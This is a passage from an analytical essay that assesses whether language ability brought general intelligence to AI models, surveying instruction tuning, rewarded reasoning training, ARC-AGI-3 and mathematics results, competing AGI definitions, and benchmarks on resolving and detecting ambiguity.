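In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) ran a much cleaner test of transfer. They further trained a language model with 137 billion parameters on 62 datasets of language problems, each written as instructions in ordinary English. They sorted the datasets into 12 types of task and left out a whole type at a time. To test whether the model could judge if one sentence implies another, for example, they removed every dataset of that type, and the paraphrase datasets too because they were similar.

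The resulting model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither was given examples in the prompt, and FLAN had not been trained on any of the task types used in the test. It also generally beat the model that Wei and colleagues had started from, so its advantage over GPT-3 did not come only from better starting data.

Three further experiments help explain the gain. Adding more types of training task usually improved performance on types left out, although sentiment analysis contributed almost nothing. Training on the same problems without instructions worked much worse. In models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, training with instructions lowered performance on new types of task, possibly because learning the training tasks used up their capacity.

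FLAN is stronger evidence of transfer than anything in the history of LUNAR or Watson, because it improved on different kinds of tasks from those it was trained on. But much of what transferred may have been the habit of following instructions. FLAN outperformed the original model on only three of seven tests that worked like ordinary text completion, where instructions add little. Instruction training probably gave users access to many abilities the model had already learned from predicting text, and added some new ones.

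### Reasoning, rewards and tools

The next improvement was to have the model write out its reasoning before answering. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes how users can prompt this with examples that include intermediate steps, or simply with "Let's think step by step". Suppose a school needs 150 pens, has 35, and wants to know how many boxes of 12 to buy. Without the steps, the model has to produce "10" immediately. With them, it can write that 150 − 35 = 115 and that 115 / 12 is about 9.6, then round up. Each number it writes becomes part of the text it uses to predict what comes next.

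Developers then trained models to reason well by rewarding correct answers, a form of reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek published one widely used method in 2024. It works as follows on the problem "How many whole numbers divide 360 exactly?", for which the training program stores the answer, 24.

1. The model writes several attempts, say eight, each with its own reasoning and final answer. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
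2. A checking program gives a reward of 1 to each attempt that ends in 24 and 0 to the others.
3. The training program compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

   advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

4. It adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and those in the others less probable.

If two of the eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = 1.7, and each wrong one has −0.6. The program repeats this over many thousands of problems. Nobody has to write worked solutions, because the program checks only the final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported that this kind of training raised a model's score on a US mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

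The method can improve a model only on problems the model already sometimes solves, which matters for the sufficiency premise. If all eight attempts fail, none is better than the others and the model learns nothing from the problem. In practice, the model gets its initial ability to solve problems from predicting text.

Tools extend the same arrangement. The model writes a command in an agreed format, for example to search the web or run a short program. Other software carries out the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Developers can reward this too, by checking whether the model's program passes its tests. A system that works through many such steps towards a goal is usually called an agent.

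### Mathematics, unfamiliar games and long tasks

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the model solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them.

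In November, AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, and a computer verified the proof. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) adds that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. This recalls the complaint that language models depend on people to put problems into a suitable form. But people had been putting this problem into suitable forms for 167 years without solving it.

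ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests the complaint more directly. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that a player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal. The player has to discover by experiment what the cells represent and what counts as winning. The score compares how many actions a system takes with how many people need when they first play, and 100 per cent means matching them on every level of every game.

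| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best frontier model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

All the named models are OpenAI's. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The adapted one also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported on the same two changes. GPT-5.6 Sol had by then solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but on the standard setup neither it nor any other frontier model got past the first level of one of the games. With the two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of that game.

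TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the adapted setup even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than at maximum effort on the standard setup. But the headline overstates the harness's role. The adapted setup contains no information about the games, and it lets the model remember its earlier thinking, as people do when they play a new game. The higher score is arguably the fairer comparison with people, although memory, an essential part of the ability, depends on software around the model.

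Zeng and colleagues gave their models more help, using software that makes a model write a program describing how the game works, test it against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With this method, models from the summer of 2026 reached about 99 per cent on the public games. Part of the credit belongs to the people who supplied a good strategy. By September, GPT-6 Astra was doing something similar without being told to. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model represented the games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. So a model can now find a useful description of a situation that nobody has described to it, at least in a small artificial world.

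However, a high score on this test does not prove that a system is general. The team that won the first milestone prize used a small model that writes and runs Python code to play (ARC Prize, 2026). The same team later won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Its system was built for these games, and nobody would expect it to prove theorems. The evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is general is that it does well on mathematics and software as well as on such games.

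Smaller models also show how limited transfer can be. In the results ARC Prize lists for November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test of still puzzles, but only 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which uses games. A better setup might raise the ARC-AGI-3 score, but skill at the puzzles evidently did not carry over to the games by itself.

The evaluator METR measures software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Akimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, reports that METR's February estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, about two working days. Models can do longer tasks mainly because users accept some failures. The Chinese news site Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that GPT-6 could work independently for 12 hours at 50 per cent reliability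 but only 70 minutes at 80 per cent.

If the model had a one-in-five chance of going wrong in every 70 minutes and never recovered, it would finish a 12-hour task only about 10 per cent of the time. It actually finishes half of them. Either it often notices and corrects its mistakes, or it fails mostly on certain kinds of task, however short they are, and probably both are true to some extent.

### Abilities that lag behind

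The same models do poorly at some tasks that look easier. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses a test called AA-Omniscience to measure how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 per cent of the questions it could not answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had guessed on only 4 per cent in an earlier run, so frequent guessing is not inevitable in language models.

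Rewarding correct answers may be one cause. In the training loop above, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, as on *Jeopardy!*, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50 per cent. Developers can penalise mistakes in this way.

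Judging research is a harder case because the answers can't be checked quickly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by five points, so this result doesn't show that Astra prefers worse proposals, but Astra showed no sign of the superiority it has in mathematics.

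It is also difficult to check how well a system runs a business until the financial results come in. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI system ran on its own. The system fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave too readily, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months.

These examples fit a pattern in which models are strongest where a program can check answers quickly and easily, as with proofs, code and games, and weaker where checking requires experience or expert judgement. One would expect this pattern if much of their recent progress came from rewarded practice. It would be harder to explain if all their abilities came from their command of language, because they should then also be good at writing research proposals, whose subjects are well covered in their training text.

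### Whether language brought the rest

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, takes the other view of the same history. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* reports a Scientific American interview in which he calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader capacity. On this view, which is nearly the pure form of the sufficiency premise, what a model must learn to predict text lets it do an open-ended range of things.

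The history from GPT-2 to FLAN partly supports the idea that narrow question-answering systems can lead to general intelligence by gaining semantics incrementally. Models gained a wide range of abilities that nobody had designed, mostly by training on text. But even FLAN's original training text included computer code. Current models also learn from images and rewarded practice, and they use tools and external memory, so their generality cannot show that semantics alone is enough.

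Code is arguably a language too, and LUNAR represented the meanings of questions as programs. Rewarded practice is harder to count as language ability. A model that has tried a million problems and kept what worked has learned from outcomes that were not in any text it read. Counting this as language ability would save the premise but leave it with almost no content.

Agüera y Arcas also argues that models can call on other computational modules where they are weak, so language is the gateway to ever-broader capacity. This claim is weaker and more plausible. Language can give a system access to other abilities, but somebody still has to build them, or the system has to learn them in another way. Theorem proving, for example, took a great deal of extra training, which developers could start because the model already understood the problems and occasionally solved one.

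Musser raises a different objection, that language is a separate faculty in people. Some people who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. These cases remove one reason to believe that mastering language is sufficient for general intelligence, the idea that human thought consists of language. They don't disprove that claim, because they don't show that a system could master language and still lack those other abilities.

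The best test would be to train a large model on ordinary prose alone, with no code, images or rewards, and compare it with current models. GPT-3 is a rough approximation, since it learned almost entirely from text, although web text contains some code. It could attempt a wide range of tasks but did many of them badly. This suggests that models got most of their breadth from language and much of their reliability and depth from the later additions.

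### Competing definitions of general intelligence

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted one. Huxiu contrasts four definitions, based on economic value, learning efficiency, the profile of a system's cognitive abilities, and how much it speeds up research. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

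Huxiu also argues that the disagreement proves AGI has not arrived, since the dispute would otherwise end. That does not follow, because people who use the term in four ways can go on disagreeing however capable machines become.

The most detailed definition comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines an AGI as a system that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, the paper uses a well-established theory of human mental abilities and gives equal weight to ten of them, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 per cent, which AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* describes as "roughly halfway to AGI". The scores predate all the results of 2026, so they are now useful mainly for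 showing where the gaps were, the largest of which was in storing new long-term memories.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that fixing the ten abilities in advance stops anyone from later narrowing the test to the parts on which a favoured system does well. It also finds the definition unclear on whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted.

Equal weights cause another problem. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new from one session to the next is generally intelligent at all, whatever it scores elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) responds to this kind of worry by changing how the ten scores combine:

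overall score = ((*x*₁^*p* + *x*₂^*p* + … + *x*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

Each *x* is the score for one ability, from 0 to 1. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as *p* gets smaller, the weakest abilities count for more. A system with perfect scores on nine abilities and zero on memory gets 90 per cent if *p* is 1, 81 per cent if *p* is 0.5 and 35 per cent if *p* is 0.1. How close the same system is to general intelligence therefore depends largely on whether one ability can make up for another.

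In people, a severe weakness in one of these abilities usually impairs everything else, which is a reason to choose a small *p*. Models' abilities follow a different pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra matched people on games that require memory once software preserved its earlier reasoning. This works within a game, but a person who had worked out 20 such games would also be better prepared for the next. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 discards the shorthand it invents and cannot build on it in later tasks. Learning therefore accumulates mainly when developers train the next model.

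Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had already argued in 2023 that AGI had arrived. They separated generality from level of ability, and considered the early large language models weak but general because the models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. The argument is sound if "general" refers only to breadth. But the usual definition also requires close to human performance, and in 2023 models fell well short of that on most long tasks.

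Many of the old reasons for not calling models AGI have since disappeared. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd wrote that, for example, models could not yet finish the children's game Pokémon and were weaker than experts at novel research and at leading a company. By July 2026, OpenAI had reported that a model had completed a Pokémon game, and mathematicians would now hesitate to say that models are weaker at novel research. The San Francisco shop suggests that models are still weaker at leading a company.

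Two longtime AGI researchers whom Musser interviewed remain unconvinced. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet and should learn better from far less text than people read. His objection concerns transfer, because a system that carried over more from each thing it learned would need fewer examples. It would count decisively against the models if AGI meant efficient learning, but less so if AGI meant the ability to do what people can, however much data that took. Goertzel, who has used GPT-6 Astra, finds that it is faster than he is but does nothing he could not do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. This may be a fair description of Astra, but a system that could do everything Goertzel can would meet most definitions of AGI.

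Surveys have also found widespread doubt about the route. In a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about scaling, but developers have since also relied heavily on rewarded practice and tools. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a spring 2026 poll in which the median expert expected AI to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming it does so this century. That is a much higher standard than the breadth of an educated adult, and the experts answered before the summer and autumn results in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3.

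## Choosing the intended reading of an ambiguous sentence

A model that proves theorems may still misread an ordinary sentence, and many sceptics have considered reading the harder problem. Some ambiguous sentences leave the reader without enough information to choose a meaning. Others have only one sensible reading, which people find from the surrounding text and from world knowledge. The main kinds of ambiguity are:

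- Word sense: in "The bat flew out of the attic", "bat" could mean a piece of sports equipment, but only the animal flies out of attics.
- Attachment: in "Sam ate the pasta with a fork", grammar allows "with a fork" to describe the pasta, as "with cheese" would.
- Scope: "A flag hung outside every house" could mean that a single flag hung outside all the houses, but readers assume that each house had its own.
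- Reference: in "Maria thanked Elena because she had helped with the move", "she" could be either woman, but people thank those who have helped them.

### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, argued that machines could not choose the right word sense even in some very simple sentences. His example was "The box was in the pen," said after a boy called John has looked for his toy box and finally found it. A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. Readers choose the enclosure because they know that a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen and small enough to fit in a playpen.

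The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that a program could work out a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for an intelligent reader, who already knows the sizes of things. A program that takes "pen" to be a writing instrument whenever "inkstand" is nearby will read "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but misread "The inkstand was in the pen".

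Colleagues asked why nobody could simply give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel answered that the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". In a sense, people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the same inferences in the same situations.

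He also warned against judging progress by the number of readings a program had ruled out. A 20-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible combinations of English words. If a program settles 16 of the words and leaves three translations for each of the other four, only 3⁴ = 81 combinations remain, and the job looks nearly finished. Bar-Hillel expected the remaining words to take many times the effort already spent. He accepted that such sentences might be rare in scientific texts, but thought a translation service would need human editors as long as they occurred at all.

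Part of this argument has held up. The words around "pen" do not give the sizes of boxes and playpens, and the history of Cyc suggests that people could not have entered all such facts by hand. But the argument wrongly assumed that they would have to. Language models learn a great deal about sizes from texts that people wrote for other reasons, and a model that can compare numbers doesn't need to store the fact that eight is more than five. The paper's forecast for "the foreseeable future" was right for decades, but its claim that no "existing or imaginable program" could choose the right sense of "pen" was wrong.

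### Winograd schemas

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test based on the same kind of knowledge. It is named after Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU and whose thesis contained the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but it means the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated".

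Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, tell the history of the test, which two of them had helped to create. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In the best-known schema, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large or too small. "It" is the trophy if the word is "large" and the suitcase if the word is "small". To work this out, a reader needs to know that an object has to be smaller than its container, as with the box and the pen.

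Levesque's rules exclude sentences with easy clues. They exclude a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, since pills cannot be pregnant. They also exclude one about a racecar that passed a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. Using pairs of sentences removes many other clues. For example, a program that always picks the nearer noun will get one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong, so its expected score is 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

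Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, could produce only about three an hour. The main difficulty was that English restricts how people use pronouns, whatever the facts are. After reading "Barbara has two sons, Carl and David, but Ann has no children", people take "Her children are in elementary school" to be about Ann and are then puzzled, even though Barbara is the one with children. A program therefore needs knowledge of both the world and how English speakers use pronouns, and has to learn which one prevails.

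In the only contest, held in 2016, six programs tried 60 pronoun problems from published writing, and the best scored 58 per cent. Kocijan and colleagues report that most of the others used hand-written knowledge that covered only the facts needed for the published examples. These programs did no better than chance on new examples.

A language model can be used to choose what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large" without special rules about trophies. In a method from 2018, a program replaces "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and uses the model to calculate which version is more probable. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) lists how scores rose on the standard set of 273 such problems.

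| System | Year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with added common-sense knowledge | 2016 | 52.8% |
| Program that searches for evidence | 2018 | 57.1% |
| Group of language models | 2018 | 63.8% |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 70.7% |
| BERT, trained on similar problems | 2019 | 72.2% |
| RoBERTa, trained on similar problems | 2019 | 83.1% |
| RoBERTa, trained on WinoGrande | 2019 | 90.1% |
| People, in two studies | 2015 and 2019 | 92.1% and 96.5% |

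### WinoGrande and the dispute over statistical cues

Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would lead engineers to look for "clever tricks" that solved this one narrow problem without understanding language. Some of the problems had easy clues. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. People often talk about repairing roofs and rarely about repairing trees, so a program can answer from word associations alone. Other researchers found such clues in 37 of the 273 problems.

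Sakaguchi and colleagues tried to build a larger set without such clues. They paid people online to write pairs of sentences, each using a word from a randomly chosen how-to article so that the subjects would vary. After other workers checked the problems, 53,000 of 77,000 remained. The researchers then filtered the remaining problems as follows.

1. They trained RoBERTa on a few thousand of the problems and used it to turn each of the others into a vector.
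2. They trained 64 very simple classifiers, each on a random sample of 10,000 problems, to predict from the vector alone which of the two options was right.
3. They removed the problems that the classifiers most often got right without having trained on them, up to 500 at a time. A problem could go only if at least 75 per cent of these predictions were right.
4. They repeated the last two steps until few such problems were left.

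In one pair that they removed, one climber used beginner walls and the other used advanced ones, "because he was very weak" in one sentence and "very strong" in the other. A program can solve it by matching the unflattering word to the person described less favorably. In a pair that they kept, two boys woke up at nine and six, and the program had to work out which of them had less time to get ready for school.

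RoBERTa scored 79.1 per cent on the filtered problems, against 94.0 per cent for people. It needed about 41,000 training problems to reach that score, and with only 800 it scored 59 per cent. The filter may have exaggerated the gap between RoBERTa and people, because it relied on RoBERTa's own vectors and so may also have removed problems that RoBERTa had solved properly.

There was also some evidence of transfer. Training on WinoGrande raised RoBERTa's score on COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, from 86.4 to 90.6 per cent. Sakaguchi and colleagues warned that the two sets might share some shortcuts.

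By 2022 the makers of the original test had given up on it as a measure of common sense. They had assumed that a program would need common sense to resolve the pronouns because people seem to use it, an assumption Kocijan and colleagues called a mistake. They pointed out that the fact behind the trophy sentence, that an object doesn't fit into a container too small for it, also matters for packing a suitcase, following a film or programming a robot. But a model trained on pronoun problems may be able to use the fact only for pronouns. The test also leaves out many ordinary pronouns, such as "they" in "I went to the hospital but they sent me home", where no earlier phrase names the people meant.

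This is a strong objection to treating RoBERTa's 90 per cent as evidence of general ability. It is weaker for GPT-4, which was not built for pronoun problems and scored 87.5 per cent on WinoGrande after seeing only a few examples, though even a general model might depend on familiar wording.

*WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on WinoGrande sentences rewritten so that the missing word came at the end. All ten did worse than on the originals. Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) fell from 78 to 70 per cent, and OPT (66 billion) fell from 69 to 58. Memorised answers did not explain the original scores, since very few of the WinoGrande problems used had appeared online.

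However, the rewriting also changed how the researchers scored the models, so some of the drop may come from the scoring. For the original sentences, they filled in each option and compared how probable the words *after* the blank were. With the blank at the end, they had to compare the probabilities of the options themselves, which can favor a common word regardless of what the sentence is about. The models, released between 2022 and 2024, were also fairly weak.

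### Emoji and tone

A Winograd schema contains, in one or two sentences, everything the reader needs apart from world knowledge. In conversation, people also use what was said earlier and guess at one another's attitudes. *EMODIS* (Huang, Yu and Yi, 2026) tests models on this with 1,000 short texts, each containing an emoji that could mean two things. In one, a woman posts a bomb emoji after an announcement. The emoji means a shock if the context is surprising news, and a real bomb if the context is a discussion of military action. The model reads the text with each context in turn and answers a question about it in a word or phrase.

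| Model | Single answers right | Both answers right | Both right when meaning depended on social intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.2% | 58.8% | 54.2% |
| Ernie Bot 4.0 | 71.8% | 52.5% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 68.2% | 48.0% | 28.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.5% | 36.7% | 27.6% |
| People | 90.6% | 88.5% | 89.3% |

GPT-4 also graded the answers, but in a sample it agreed with human graders at least 90 per cent of the time for every model, so the gap between models and people is probably real. The gap was widest for social intent, such as whether a friendly emoji is sincere or patronising. Gemini 2.5 got both answers right for 63 per cent of the texts that depended on the timing of events, but for only 29 per cent of those that depended on social intent. People did about equally well on the two kinds of text.

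Huang and colleagues take the gap between the first two columns as a sign that models often stick to one meaning when the context changes, but the figures do not establish this. If GPT-4's mistakes in the two contexts were unrelated, it would get both right 0.752 × 0.752 = 57 per cent of the time, close to the actual 58.8. The researchers also report that GPT-4 gave different answers in the two contexts for only 41 per cent of the texts. That cannot be right if it got both correct for 59 per cent, because the two correct answers always differ.

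The answers for individual emoji are better evidence of a fixed preference. The literal meaning was correct in half of the 34 cases with a red lantern. The small model LLaMA-7B gave a literal meaning in only two of the 34, and GPT-4 in 15. Weak models seem to rely heavily on an emoji's usual meaning, and stronger ones much less.

### Noticing that a sentence has two readings

Each Winograd schema has a right answer, so a program can get a perfect score without ever detecting an ambiguity. But a good reader also notices when neither the text nor world knowledge settles the meaning.

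In 2023, Alisa Liu and colleagues tested whether language models can identify the different readings of an ambiguous sentence. They used AmbiEnt, a collection of sentence pairs where the task is to judge whether one sentence implies the other. For example, "Ana saw the child with the telescope" implies that the child had a telescope on one reading but not on the other, so a complete answer includes both judgements. Human judges accepted 32 per cent of GPT-4's attempts to spell out the different readings, compared with 90 per cent of those in the collection.

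Results for scope were much better. Gaurav Kamath and colleagues reported in 2024 that in some tests, some models, including GPT-4, chose people's preferred reading more than 90 per cent of the time. Several models were also sensitive to the ambiguity in much the same way as people.

Choosing a reading of a sentence can conflict with noticing that it is ambiguous. *CORRECT-DETECT* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) measured both with 1,930 sentences that mention two people and use a pronoun. About half were fairly clear, such as "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question." The others were ambiguous, such as "The sister-in-law texted Amanda because she is moving abroad soon." The paper tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both from 2024, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, from 2025, with several forms of instruction.

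| Who answered, and how | Clear sentences answered correctly | Ambiguous sentences noticed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 77% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1, plain question | 90% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1, told to reason about possible ambiguity | 43% | 75% |
| GPT-4o, plain question | 88% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told it may answer "Ambiguous" | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-4o, asked whether the context can settle the ambiguity | 5% | 99.6% |
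| o3, told it may answer "Ambiguous" | 42% | 73% |

When asked a plain question, the models usually named somebody. When the instructions mentioned ambiguity, GPT-4o identified about 80 per cent or more of the ambiguous sentences but got most of the clear ones wrong. Llama 3.1 still missed more than half of the ambiguous sentences under four of the five instructions that mentioned ambiguity. GPT-4o could distinguish the two kinds of sentence to some extent. In the fifth row of the table, it identified 83 per cent of the ambiguous sentences and called at most 58 per cent of the clear ones ambiguous, since it answered the other 42 per cent correctly. But it was poor at judging how much doubt should count as ambiguity.

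The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models because people had more ways to answer. People used a five-point scale from "definitely Matthew" through "mostly ambiguous" to "definitely Joshua". A "probably" answer counted as correct for a clear sentence if it named the right person, and as noticing the ambiguity for an ambiguous sentence, so anyone who always said "probably" could do well on both measures. Under most of the instructions in the table, the models could only give a name or answer "Ambiguous".

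Shore and colleagues also gave the models the same five-point scale as people, which allows a better comparison. People moved strongly towards the middle of the scale when a sentence was ambiguous. GPT-4o moved only slightly and Llama 3.1 hardly at all, so they were less sensitive to ambiguity than people. The models' answers also depended on gender, which was irrelevant to the task. On clear sentences, GPT-4o chose the right person with full confidence 52 per cent of the time when the names and pronouns were male, but only 35 per cent of the time when they were female. For people, the figures were 53 and 49 per cent.

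The researchers repeated part of the experiment with 62 pairs of items from AmbiEnt. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 identified 0 to 21 per cent of the ambiguities, depending on the instructions, but did much better on the unambiguous versions. A model that is oversensitive to ambiguity in pronouns can therefore miss nearly every ambiguity in another task.

### Confidence after instruction training

*Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why models commit to one reading. The researchers collected 5,712 short sentences and phrases, of which 2,414 were structurally ambiguous. One is the Chinese for "small pet shop", which can mean a small shop or a shop for small pets. They tested freely available models with up to 32 billion parameters from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families.

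When the models had to say in one word whether a phrase was ambiguous, their accuracy ranged from 43 to 63 per cent. A program that always answered "no" would have scored 58 per cent, and only two of the 12 models beat that. Larger and newer models were not consistently better. Many models gave the same answer almost regardless of the phrase. Writing out their reasoning made their answers more balanced but often less accurate.

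Some of the mistakes are disagreements about what counts as ambiguous. Qwen3-32B described both readings of a phrase that can mean "all damaged machinery" or "completely damaged machinery", then called the phrase unambiguous because one reading was more natural. That is wrong by the linguists' definition, but many people would probably say the same. Mo and colleagues report no score for ordinary readers, so their results do not show how far the models are from human level.

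Their second experiment avoided the word "ambiguous" altogether. Each model translated every sentence into English 50 times, and a program grouped the translations by meaning. The researchers then measured how widely the meanings varied:

entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the share of translations with a given meaning. If all 50 have the same meaning, the entropy is 0, and if they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69. In all 11 models tested, average entropy was higher for ambiguous sentences than for unambiguous ones. The models' translations therefore reflected the ambiguity, even though models from the same families could not reliably identify it when prompted.

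Training to follow instructions removed much of this variety. One Chinese phrase can mean "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". Before instruction training, Qwen2.5-7B produced the first meaning in 40 per cent of its translations and the second in 42 per cent. Afterwards it produced only the first, while the instruction-trained Qwen3-14B produced only the second.

Mo and colleagues regard a preference for the most common reading as a bias. One sentence could mean either that someone protects the weak or that the weak protect someone, and nearly every translation used the first meaning. But this preference uses what usually happens in the world to choose a reading, which Bar-Hillel thought machines could not do. The preference becomes a fault only when the evidence is weak and the model's output gives no sign of uncertainty, as with the cat.

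Shore and colleagues suspect that this overconfidence comes from the same incentives that lead models to guess when they lack the facts. If so, ambiguity should be easier to fix than missing knowledge, and they predict rapid improvement once the incentives change. The cat example fits this explanation, since the model had both readings available before instruction training.

### How close models are to people

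Performance on pronouns that world knowledge can settle is no longer far from human level. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) gives a September score of 91.4 per cent on 1,267 WinoGrande problems, with a range of 89.9 to 93.0 to allow for chance. People scored 94.1 per cent on the same set, but that score uses the majority vote of three people on each problem, and one person would probably score lower. The results for scope are also close to human choices, though they are older and come from fewer tests.

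The evidence on attachment is weaker. Shore and colleagues cite their earlier work on where readers attach a relative clause, in which clues from meaning changed people's readings but had very little effect on GPT models. The Chinese results mostly concern attachment and similar structural ambiguities, but they come only from fairly small models.

Models fell furthest short of people at judging tone and at noticing that a sentence has no single clear reading. Those studies tested models from 2023 to 2025, before the ones that matched people on unfamiliar games, so the size of the gap in late 2026 is uncertain. Better reasoning alone may not close it, since o3 did no better than GPT-4o at combining correct answers with appropriate doubt.

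These results count against the view that wider coverage must add possible readings faster than it adds clues for choosing among them. Models that cover nearly every subject now choose far better than the narrow programs of 2016 did, and they learned most of the necessary facts from ordinary text. That view is stronger where the text contains no decisive clue, because wider coverage then gives a model more readings to choose from, and a confident choice hides the ambiguity from the user.

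## Supplying what a question leaves unsaid

Anyone who knows the usual sizes of toy boxes and playpens can work out what "The box was in the pen" means. But "Who was the president?" leaves out the year, and perhaps the country. World knowledge makes some years more likely than others, but only the person asking knows which they meant.

Questions like this are common. In 2020 Sewon Min and colleagues released AmbigQA, a collection based on 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google, and reported that more than half of such questions were ambiguous. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, sort the ambiguities into types, including these:

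| What is unclear | Question | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Time | "Who was the president?" | Any year |
| Which of several namesakes | "Who is Ben Stone?" | Several unrelated characters |
| Version | "Who played Annie?" | The films of 1982, 1999 and 2014 |
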